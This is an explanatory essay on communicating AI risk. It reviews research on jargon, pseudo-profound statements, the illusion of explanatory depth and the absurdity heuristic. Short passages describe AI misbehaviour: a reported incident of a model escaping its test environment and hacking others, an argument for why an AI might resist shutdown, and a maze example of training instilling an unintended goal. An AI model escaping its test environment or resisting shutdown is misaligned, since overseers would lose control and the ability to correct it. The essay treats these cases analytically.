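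Forum writers disagree about whether jargon does more good than harm. *Against jargon* (2017) argues that new terms can alienate outsiders and make it harder to talk to people in other fields, though a term for a central idea can help newcomers see that there is something to learn. *When you shouldn't use EA jargon and how to avoid it* is a post for effective altruists, whose movement has close ties to AI safety. One commenter on it replies that a standard term saves everyone from working out how to express an idea each time, and that getting people to adopt your language draws them into your worldview. If so, a shared vocabulary can spread beliefs whether or not they are right.

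*Dreams of AI alignment* warns that technical terms can mislead the people who use them. In training, for example, a "discount rate" is a number that sets how much future rewards count. The name makes it easy to assume that the trained system will discount the future in the same way, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence.

The advice on how to write for outsiders is just as mixed. *3 suggestions about jargon in EA* recommends explaining a term or linking to an explanation at first use. Shulman is doubtful. "You can tell them what the terms mean, but it doesn’t matter," she told Ohio State University, because readers already feel that the message isn't for them. *Meta alignment communication guide* puts getting the broad idea across ahead of perfect accuracy, and *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk* fears that talk of "paperclip foom" may cost credibility. (The phrase refers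 to a thought experiment in which an AI that wants to make paperclips rapidly improves itself, with disastrous results.)

*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) argues that simpler words are not enough to make an argument clear to lay readers. Its author criticises a summary in which an orangutan uses a stick to "control" juice while humans "control" the orangutan. Every word is familiar, but few people outside the field use "control" that way. The author admits not having tested the advice rigorously.

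Brigitte Nerlich, who studies science communication, says in her post *Public engagement with AI* (2025) that terms like "mesa-optimising" point to important distinctions but sound like esoteric philosophy to an outsider. When she came across Cruz and Lombrozo's paper, she wondered how their experiments would turn out with AI jargon.

### What might happen with AI jargon

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how jargon affects lay readers' responses to arguments about AI risk. The closest study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), compared descriptions that treat AI systems like people with descriptions that don't. One version included the claim that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other included the claim that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.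 The wording had little or no effect on people's views about losing control of AI or about safety testing. Articles warning of catastrophe did change people's views, so the survey could detect a change. But "think" is an everyday word, so the study gives little evidence about the effect of words that readers don't know.

Other tests compare messages with different content. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that warnings about jobs and children moved its 1,063 respondents more than warnings about extinction did. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments for AI risk. Warnings from the heads of AI companies also left conservatives unconvinced in the focus groups for Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), but a plain account of a real incident, in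 which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked others, persuaded people across the groups. If appeals to authority do so little on this subject, using jargon to sound like an expert may not help a writer much.

Jargon could still help by seeming to fill gaps in an argument. Suppose an essay claims that an advanced AI might resist being switched off because advanced AIs tend to protect themselves. This explanation is circular, but if Cruz and Lombrozo's results carry over, lay readers should find it more satisfying with "owing to instrumental convergence" added. The missing reason is that a system can't reach its goal, whatever the goal is, after it is switched off. An essay that gives this reason should gain nothing from adding the term, and should be less clear if it uses the term instead.

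The same goes for dismissing AI risk on the grounds that language models can't have goals because they are "autoregressive". The word means only that a model produces text piece by piece, each piece based on the ones before. The writer would still have to show why such a system can't have goals.

These predictions extrapolate from experiments on candy and landfills, and they could be wrong. Cruz and Lombrozo think the effect they found depends on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate. Readers may make that assumption about "charged leptons", which sounds like school physics, but not about "mesa-optimizer" or "P(doom)".

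Technical terms that look like ordinary words may cause a different problem, because readers may not notice that they are jargon. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 21 percent of people in one survey took AI "hallucinations" literally, when the word means that a system has made something up. Someone who reads that researchers are working on "alignment" or "control" may likewise assume the everyday meaning and misunderstand without noticing.

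## Why do some readers find empty statements profound?

Cruz and Lombrozo's invented jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but those explanations were otherwise in plain English and had a definite subject. Other psychologists have asked people to rate whole sentences with no clear meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". They call these sentences *pseudo-profound bullshit*, borrowing the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who meant something different by it.

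### Indifferent or empty

In *On bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) argued that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". Liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas bullshitters say whatever suits their purpose without caring whether it is true. In one of his examples, Fania Pascal, recovering from a tonsil operation, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this reaction absurdly intolerant, but thinks Wittgenstein reacted this way because he saw Pascal as not even trying to describe her feeling accurately.

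Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can have a clear meaning, as Pascal's remark did, and can even be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is objectionable only because of how it was made. Readers therefore often can't detect bullshit from the words alone.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied the audience rather than the speaker. They used "bullshit" for text that implies a meaning but does not contain an adequate one. This is closer to the view of another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, who held that bullshit is unclear writing that nobody can make clear. Bullshit in this sense does not depend on whether the writer cares about the truth. A mystic who cares deeply about the truth may write an empty sentence, and a press officer may write a clear one without caring whether it is true.

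### Rating random sentences

Pennycook and colleagues took ten sentences from two websites that assemble buzzwords at random into grammatical English. One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on spirituality and alternative medicine, and the other uses a list of New Age vocabulary. In the first experiment, 279 undergraduates rated each sentence from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27 percent of the students gave the sentences an average above 3.

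Pennycook and colleagues conclude that the students largely failed to notice that the sentences were bullshit, but an average of 2.6 is weak evidence for that. Four of the five options are degrees of profundity, so a student who answered at random would average 3. The instructions also asked students to think about what each sentence might mean, and a cooperative student could usually come up with a meaning and would then be rating their own thought. For example, they might interpret "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as "people who feel whole are less troubled by everything around them".

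In later experiments, people found empty sentences less profound on average than motivational quotations, but much more profound than mundane statements. In one experiment, 114 people gave an average of 3.05 to quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and 2.72 to the empty sentences, which this time included some of Chopra's vaguest real tweets. They gave only 1.44 to mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", so they were willing to use the bottom of the scale. In another experiment, 232 people rated only quotations and random sentences, and the gap was wider, at 3.13 against 2.29.

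In the first experiment, students who rated the empty sentences as more profound tended to do worse on a vocabulary test (a correlation of −0.37) and on problems whose obvious answer is wrong (−0.33). They were also more likely to hold religious beliefs (0.27). A correlation of −0.33 means that one measure accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in the other, so these tendencies have many exceptions.

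### Generous readers and undiscerning readers

People can rate empty sentences as profound for different reasons. Suppose Anna gives both empty sentences and meaningful quotations a 4, while Ben gives the empty sentences a 4 and the quotations a 2. Their average rating of the empty sentences, which Pennycook and colleagues call *bullshit receptivity*, is the same. But only Ben finds the empty sentences more profound than the meaningful ones, since Anna rates everything highly.

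To tell such readers apart, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for the empty sentences from their average for the quotations, and called the result *bullshit sensitivity*. Anna scores 0 and Ben scores −2. Rating everything higher by the same amount doesn't change the score. Someone who gives the empty sentences a 4 and the quotations a 5 scores 1, and so does a harsher reader who gives them a 1 and a 2.

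These are the correlations in the experiment with 232 people. An asterisk marks those that did not differ significantly from zero.

| | Rating of empty sentences | Rating of quotations | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on reasoning problems | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10* |
| Paranormal belief | 0.30 | 0.11* | −0.21 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.03* |
| Belief in alternative medicine | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.08* |

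People who believed in conspiracy theories or alternative medicine rated the empty sentences higher, but they also rated the real quotations higher, so those links seem to mostly reflect a general tendency to give high ratings. The link with paranormal belief remains after accounting for this tendency. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Better reasoners were significantly more sensitive to the difference between empty sentences and real quotations in the experiment with 114 people (0.23). In this larger experiment, they were significantly more sensitive only after the researchers left out people who had heard of Chopra (0.19).

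The result for paranormal belief may partly reflect taste. The random sentences are full of spiritual vocabulary, while the quotations are about things like rivers and rain. People who enjoy talk of cosmic awareness may rate the random sentences higher, and people who dislike it may rate them lower, without either group checking whether the sentences mean anything. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets should have been matched more closely.

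### Physics, famous names and management

In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) used more closely matched sentences. They replaced the main words in real laws of physics with random terms from a physics glossary, producing phrases like "magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". About 900 Americans rated how truthful these sentences and some real laws seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The real laws averaged 3.01 and the nonsense 2.75. Most people probably couldn't check either kind, so they may have chosen ratings near the middle because they couldn't tell.

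People who believed more strongly in science rated the nonsense slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12), but they also rated the real laws slightly higher (0.15). Social conservatives rated the nonsense higher (0.18) but not the real laws (0.04), so a general tendency to give high ratings doesn't explain their responses. People who enjoy thinking were a little better at telling the two apart (0.12), and people who trust their intuition were a little worse (−0.12). Each of these two traits accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in that ability.

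Naming a famous author can also make an empty sentence seem more profound. *Who said it?* (2020) found this effect in two experiments, but no consistent effect on meaningful quotations. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed people in 24 countries obscure statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru, and people thought more highly of the scientist's. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, the difference was largest among atheists, while religious people tended to see significance in both.

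Levy argues in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* that knowing who wrote a text can rationally affect how good it seems. If a writer has usually made sense before, a puzzling sentence of theirs is more likely to be worth the effort of working out. But Dan Sperber, who studies how ideas spread, describes a *guru effect* in which this trust goes wrong. Followers assume that an incomprehensible statement by their guru must be deep, so they admire the guru even more, partly for sentences that nobody has understood.

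*New study finds link between receptivity to "corporate bullshit" and weaker leadership* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four surveys of 1,018 working adults in which Shane Littrell, a researcher at Cornell University, studied office language. Participants rated how much "business savvy" they saw in real quotations from executives and in random strings of corporate buzzwords. According to Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*, Littrell excluded from the analysis six real statements that were virtually indistinguishable from the random ones. Excluding them helps to build a clean scale, but it makes real corporate speech look more distinct from nonsense than it is.

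People who were more impressed by the random statements did worse on tests of workplace decision-making. Insurance Business' *‘Corporate Bull----’* reports that in one of the surveys, people who were more impressed by the *real* statements did better, so the result doesn't just reflect a tendency to rate all statements highly. The article's claim that jargon-heavy cultures "weaken workplace judgment" goes further than the evidence. Littrell measured people's reactions to the statements and their decision-making at one time, and people who reason less carefully might be worse at both tasks.

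Littrell thinks that almost anyone can fall for empty language in the right setting, and that a manager who laughs at "vibrational energies" may be impressed by "blue-sky thinking". Evans and colleagues found that people who rated spiritual nonsense highly also tended to rate scientific nonsense highly (a correlation of 0.60), which suggests a more general tendency. But with a correlation of that size, many people could still fall for only one kind, and part of it presumably comes from readers like Anna, who rate everything highly.

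PsyPost's *The psychology of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2024) describes a study in which people overestimated their own ability to tell meaningful statements from meaningless ones and underestimated other people's. A reader's confidence that they can spot empty statements is therefore weak evidence that they can.

### Empty sentences in long arguments

In these experiments, participants judged how profound, truthful or savvy short statements seemed. None tested whether an empty sentence makes an argument more convincing. In a long text, the surrounding sentences may supply a meaning that a sentence lacks by itself. For example, a slogan at the end of a chapter may seem empty to someone who hasn't read the chapter but be a fair summary to someone who has.

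A vague sentence can also hide a gap in an argument. Suppose an essay says that "intelligence is always embedded in a world" and concludes that no AI could ever threaten humanity. The quoted sentence might mean that a mind needs a body, or only that what counts as clever depends on the circumstances. The second reading is easier to accept, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A reader who accepts the sentence in the second sense and then reasons as if it had the first won't notice the missing step. The same could happen in an essay that moves from "a superintelligence would transcend every boundary" to the conclusion that no safeguard could work.

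A sentence or a piece of jargon can also look empty to outsiders but have a meaning for specialists. One of the real laws that Evans and colleagues used is, roughly, that no engine can run in a cycle whose only result is to turn heat from a source at a single temperature into work. Many participants may have found it as baffling as the nonsense. But it implies that nobody can build a ship powered only by heat drawn from the sea, and engineers can work out what else it forbids.

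### What does the sentence rule out?

One way to test whether a sentence is empty is to ask what can't happen if it is true, or what would have to be different if it were false.

| Sentence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "Newborn babies require constant attention" | Newborns who do well when left alone for days |
| The law about engines | A ship that runs just by drawing heat from the sea |
| "A wet person does not fear the rain" | As a metaphor, that a threat still deters people who have already suffered what it threatens |
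| "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you" | Readers who don't care what others think, but perhaps not many of them |
| "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | Nothing definite, until someone decides what the words mean |

The sentence about being liked comes from an experiment that Pennycook and colleagues recount. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, taken from an astrology book, and let each of them think it was written just for them. Every student accepted at least 8 of its 13 statements. Such statements mean something, but they fit so many people that they tell a reader very little about any one person, so emptiness is often a matter of degree.

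The test works best if the reader first puts the sentence into plain words and then keeps to that version for the rest of the argument. Littrell similarly advises restating the message as a concrete claim and then asking what evidence would support it. For plans and recommendations, it is useful to ask what actions they rule out. Munis (2026), in *Liking corporate BS may be a sign you’re bad at decision-making*, gives the example of a colleague who talks about "leveraging the company's adaptive strategy". A listener could ask what the company will stop doing, or what it would have done without the strategy.

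A reader who can't say what a sentence rules out may just not understand it. A better check is to ask two people who use the sentence, separately, what it rules out. If they give the same answer, the sentence probably has a meaning that the reader hasn't learned. If their answers conflict, it is too vague to support a conclusion that depends on one of them. This check doesn't suit definitions and mathematical truths, which can be useful without ruling out any possible state of the world.

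A sentence can also pass the test and be false. The claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 rules out every other year, including 1949, the correct one.

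## Why do people overestimate how well they understand something?

A reader may feel sure they understand a sentence until someone asks what it rules out. Similarly, people may believe they can explain how something works until they try, which is called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, people who think they know how a zip works may find they can only say that the slider joins the teeth on the way up and parts them on the way down. That describes what a zip does, but to explain how it works, they would have to add that the channel inside the slider brings the two rows together at an angle, so that each tooth hooks into the gap between two teeth opposite.

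### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used sample explanations of how a crossbow works, which illustrated ratings of 1, 4 and 7. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.

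According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009), participants rated their understanding again after each explanation they gave, after a question that only someone who grasped the mechanism could answer, and after reading an expert's explanation. Each time they rated what they had known at the start, so learning from the expert should not have raised the rating. Ratings dropped strongly at each stage, and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

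Later studies that measured only the first drop found it modest. For instance, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices and explained one of them. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60 (*d* = 0.20).

Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in people's self-ratings for other kinds of knowledge. *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta as examples. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more than general overconfidence. Trout's argument about the feeling of understanding lacked evidence of this kind.

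The difference between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge may be less clear than it first seemed. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found an illusion of understanding for familiar film plots but not for common procedures. When the list of items included procedures, participants showed no illusion at all, so the drop in ratings seems to depend partly on what else people are rating.

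### Where the feeling comes from

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. One is that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and may not notice that they are getting most of the explanation from looking at the bicycle, not from memory. Another is that a mechanism can be explained at several levels, and people may mistake understanding one level for understanding the levels below it. A person who learns that brakes slow a car down gets a rush of insight, and may assume they also know what the brake lines and pads do.

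Explanations also lack a clear end point, which makes it hard for people to test their own understanding. Someone who names the capital of France has finished, but an explanation of brakes could stop at the pads, at friction, or at how friction turns motion into heat. Finally, people rarely explain mechanisms, so they have few past failures to learn from. They cook pasta and retell films much more often, so they soon discover what they have forgotten.

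In everyday language, asking how something works can mean asking how to use it. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People who rate their understanding highly may therefore be right about how to *use* the device, and the drop in ratings might only show that they have realised what the question meant. To test this, Meyers and colleagues ran two further experiments in which they told participants at the outset that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next, and ratings still fell.

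Wilson discusses a statistical explanation, *regression to the mean*. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance errors, so they tend to move towards the average when people rate the same thing again. But regression raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it can't lower the average of a whole group unless the experimenters picked items that people had rated unusually highly.

Keil also thinks the feeling of understanding is useful, because it helps people decide when to stop looking for more information. Nobody has time to learn how everything works, and a driver can get by without knowing what is inside a brake line. The feeling becomes a problem when a decision depends on a detail the person doesn't know.

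### Other people's knowledge

People may also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in 2016 by describing invented natural phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to find, even though they never saw it. Sloman and Rabb concluded that people fail to separate their own knowledge from other people's. Wilson gives the example that nearly everyone knows people need oxygen to live, but few can say why.

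The result has at least two other possible explanations. Participants might have inferred that anything scientists have explained must be fairly easy to understand. But the effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret, which should not have made the phenomenon any harder to understand. Alternatively, participants might have counted whatever they could look up as part of their understanding. In that case they were using a loose standard of understanding and were not confused about what they knew themselves. The secrecy result fits this explanation as well as it fits Sloman and Rabb's.

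Sloman and Rabb's participants had only just heard of the phenomena, so they could hardly have understood them by the stricter standard of a mechanic who can predict what changing a part will do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people increasingly count what search engines and AI can tell them as their own knowledge.

### Explaining policies

People may hold strong political views partly because they think they know how policies work. If so, trying to explain a policy might soften those views. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. After each person explained two of the policies, the average rating people gave their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

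Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as each opinion's distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 for neutral to 3 for the strongest support or opposition. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have just felt obliged to sound less certain after a poor explanation, so another 111 people gave their opinions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19.

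In a second experiment, with 112 people, some explained how a policy works and others listed reasons for their opinion of it. Explaining made opinions more moderate, but listing reasons did not. Fernbach and colleagues argue that a reason can appeal to values or hearsay, so people can give one without noticing gaps in their knowledge. The evidence for this difference was fragile, because Fernbach and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.05 but their published test statistic gives a value of about 0.051.

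In a third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group, keep it or turn it down. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications, two of the second experiment (306 and 405 people) and one of the third (343 people). Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining the policies, but their opinions did not become more moderate, and none of the key effects was statistically significant.

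In 2022 Sloman, who was on the original team, and Marc-Lluís Vives proposed that explaining how a policy works moderates people's opinions of it only in some cases. One plausible exception is when the opinion rests on values. Someone who opposes a tax on principle doesn't need to know how it works, so discovering that they don't know gives them no reason to change their mind.

In 2023, Walker and colleagues reported the opposite of the original finding. According to FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, their study was larger, and people took *more* extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words. This fits older research, which had found that people's attitudes often become more extreme when they think about why they hold them, and someone explaining a policy can easily start arguing for or against it.

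Trying to explain a policy seems to lower people's opinion of their own understanding, but there is little reason to expect it to moderate their views. Moderation wouldn't always be an improvement, because a person who can't explain how a policy works may still have good grounds for a firm view, such as the agreement of independent experts or the policy's record in other countries. It also isn't clear that people who have discovered their ignorance are easier to persuade. They can be harder to persuade, according to the title of a thesis by Humiston and Rand (2023), *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*.

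### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual account of the illusion is that trying to explain something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it. If so, explaining a zip should not change what people think they know about snow. Meyers and colleagues found that it does. Their participants rated six items, explained one and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom and explained nothing. These are the average changes on the seven-point scale:

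| Between the ratings, people | Items rated | Six devices (experiment 2) | Devices, nature and economics (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained one item | The item they explained | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Explained one item | The other five | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Copied out a description | All six | −0.19 | −0.15 |

Even people who explained nothing lowered their ratings, perhaps because they took the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Most earlier studies had no such control, so some of the drop they found may have had the same cause. In the second experiment, explaining a device lowered people's ratings for that device by only 0.17 points more than copying did, and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.046). In the third experiment, the difference was 0.06 points. Each person explained only one item, so these estimates are less precise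 than those for the five items they didn't explain.

The drop for unexplained items was clearer. Wilson objected that participants had made all their second ratings on one page, which could lead them to compare the items. But Wilson found a similar pattern in an experiment where people explained six of twelve devices. Participants might also have guessed that they were supposed to lower every rating. Meyers and colleagues doubt this, because people who explained how speedometers work, or how snow forms, felt they understood that item better afterwards and the others less.

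*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* proposes that failing to explain something reveals gaps in what people know about it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. In support, the thesis reports that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding more when their explanations were worse than their first ratings implied, but only for the items they had explained.

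A general loss of confidence could help if it makes people listen to those who know more. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, people who had tried to explain something changed their minds on economic questions more when they learned what economists thought than when they learned what the public thought. This held even when they had only tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. The effect on confidence may not last, though. When Wilson repeated the procedure a week later, explaining lowered people's ratings again, by more than it had the first time.

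### Explainer videos

A clear explanation can also leave people thinking they have learned more than they have. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) showed trainee primary school teachers a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Afterwards the trainees rated their understanding at 3.6 out of 5, on a scale that included whether they needed to learn more. They then got about half the questions right on a test of the concept.

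Before the test, some of the trainees had to apply ideas about energy from the video to new cases, such as a car driving uphill. Their ratings fell from 3.60 to 3.30, but their test scores were no better than those of trainees who had only watched the video (49 and 50 percent). The task seems to have made them more modest without teaching them anything the test could detect.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The trainees who only watched the video did not rate themselves a second time, so some of the drop may come from repeating the question, as it did for the people who copied out a description. The rating scale also changed, because statements about the video's clarity no longer made sense after the task. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer add that ratings correlated more strongly with test scores after the task (0.36, against 0.21 for those who only watched), but this difference is not significant.

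The second study is more convincing because it compared two tasks and had both groups rate themselves twice. Self-ratings fell by 0.36 points among trainees who applied the ideas to new cases, but by only 0.17 among those who repeated what the video had said. Retelling an explanation is easier than using it, so people who only retell it are less likely to discover what they don't understand.

Written explanations can cause the same problem. An earlier experiment by the same group found no difference between video and text in what people learned or how well they thought they had understood. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2023) found that people can feel they have understood a topic well even after watching a video that presents a common misconception as fact.

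### How could an AI system get the wrong goal?

People who write about AI risk often claim that training could give a system a goal its designers did not intend, or that this could not happen. Either claim can seem obvious until the reader tries to fill in the steps.

Suppose a company trains a program to find its way out of mazes, and the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program to raise its score. A program that heads for the exit and a program that heads for the top right corner would score equally well, so the score can't distinguish them. If the company then moves the exit, the two programs will go to different places. These are the steps each side would have to explain:

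| | The program could get the wrong goal | The program could not get the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **What training rewards** | Why more than one goal earns a high score | Why only the intended goal does, perhaps because the exit moved around in training, and why no other difference between training and use matters |
| **What the program learns** | Why it would learn to seek the corner, perhaps because corners are easier to recognise than exits | Why it would learn to seek the exit, or what guides its behaviour if it has no goals at all |
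| **What it does in a new maze** | Why it would head skilfully for the corner instead of wandering about | Why it would still head for the exit, or else fail without pursuing anything |
| **What people do about it** | Why they might not notice the mistake, or might fail to correct it | Why their tests would reveal the mistake, and why more training would remove it and not just hide it |

"The AI maximises its reward" and "the AI only does what we trained it to do" sound like explanations, but they skip the second row, because neither explains what the program has learned that makes it act as it does. This is like saying that a zip's slider joins the teeth without explaining how.

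It is harder to show that something could not happen than that it could, because one has to rule out every way it might happen instead of describing just one. But something possible may still be unlikely, so someone who predicts catastrophe also has to estimate how probable each step is, and explain why the result would be so much worse than a program stuck in the corner of a maze. Someone who claims only that the wrong goal is unlikely has to estimate the same probabilities.

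A reader who tries this for a large language model will probably get stuck on the second row. The opposite view also needs that row filled in, so getting stuck is no reason to switch to it. Researchers can't yet fill in the row completely either, so a reader who assumes that experts have done so may be relying on an understanding that nobody has.

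## Is it reasonable to doubt a conclusion because it sounds absurd?

The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it is strange or unlike anything familiar. Many readers who can't work out how an AI system would come to have the wrong goal will still assume that an argument contains a mistake if it ends with machines wiping out humanity.

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as the reverse of a better-known habit, which is to judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The less an event resembles the ones we are used to, the less likely it seems. Eggs don't unscramble themselves and the dead don't come back to life, so the habit is usually right. (Yudkowsky's other examples include machines thinking.)

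Yudkowsky expects doubting a conclusion because it sounds absurd to mislead people when they know a law that should override that impression. Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise shouldn't doubt it because most things fall. This kind of doubt can also mislead people who have good statistical evidence but can't accept it because it clashes with a simple rule like "medicine cures". And it fails when the world changes so much that past experience is a poor guide to what is normal, which Yudkowsky thinks happens over any period of about fifty years. In 1913, for example, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for saying that it would soon be possible to transmit the human voice across the Atlantic.

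Yudkowsky does not think that anything can happen. As far as he knows, no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (One commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, which did not count mass as energy.)

### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky also claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has predicted the future worse than *maximum entropy*, which means spreading one's belief evenly over the possibilities (50 percent each way for a yes-or-no question). Another commenter objected that this is true only of the absurd-sounding things that later happened, and that few people remember the absurd predictions from 1900 that never came true.

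How many absurd-sounding claims would have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right? Suppose one person gives every such claim a 1 percent chance, and another gives each of them 50 percent. We can score each person by the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. This kind of average drops sharply after a confident mistake, and a perfect score is 1.

| Share of absurd-sounding claims that come true | Score for always saying 1% | Score for always saying 50% |
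|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

So a person who relies on the heuristic does worse than a coin toss only if more than about 15 percent of these claims come true. This threshold depends on what counts as ignorance. If there are ten possible outcomes and an ignorant person gives each a 10 percent chance, the threshold falls to about 4 percent.

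Nobody seems to have collected claims that people once called absurd and counted how many proved true. The nearest evidence comes from checks on old forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, so there is no sign that favoring the familiar would have helped. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, looked at 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought in 1967 were very likely by 2000. The judges, a panel of eight experts according to Open Philanthropy (2017), counted fewer than half as good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications.

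For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky chose three science fiction writers who had not become famous for being right, and had researchers score the predictions in their non-fiction. Nearly all the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent of the time, though some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as ruling out time travel. Karnofsky has a stake in the result, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history.

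Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He put the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, using a list of predictions that an admirer had cited as 86 percent correct, so accuracy scores depend a lot on who does the grading. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year. In a more generous assessment, The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right.

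If informed forecasts come true even a third of the time, someone who gave each one a 1 percent chance would do much worse than a coin toss. The same person would do better than a coin toss on Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu scored them. But many of these forecasts never sounded absurd, and strange claims in general include perpetual motion machines and messages from the dead. The share of strange claims that are true must be far below 15 percent. Yudkowsky is probably wrong about strange claims as a whole, though he may be right about technology forecasts by people who have thought about the subject.

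### A machine with an encyclopedia

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers on machine translation, was wrong in both directions. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that computers had no "semantic organ" but would get one in "the not too distant future". Bar-Hillel (1954) noted that literary people found the idea of mechanical translation frivolous, and replied that people had often ridiculed sound innovations.

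By 1960 nothing like a semantic organ existed, and he had decided that good automatic translation was out of reach because it requires knowledge of the world. To translate "the box was in the pen", for instance, you have to know that a box is more likely to fit in a child's playpen than in a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge, Bar-Hillel (1960) answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which was "utterly chimerical" and hardly worth discussing.

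Large language models now have encyclopedic knowledge and use it when they translate. They still make mistakes, but researchers have to look for them. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects examples that strong systems get wrong, including a request to translate an error message into German in fewer than 20 characters. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. He may have thought it absurd to supply that knowledge because he imagined people writing it all down for the machine. Language models instead learn it from text that people wrote for other reasons.

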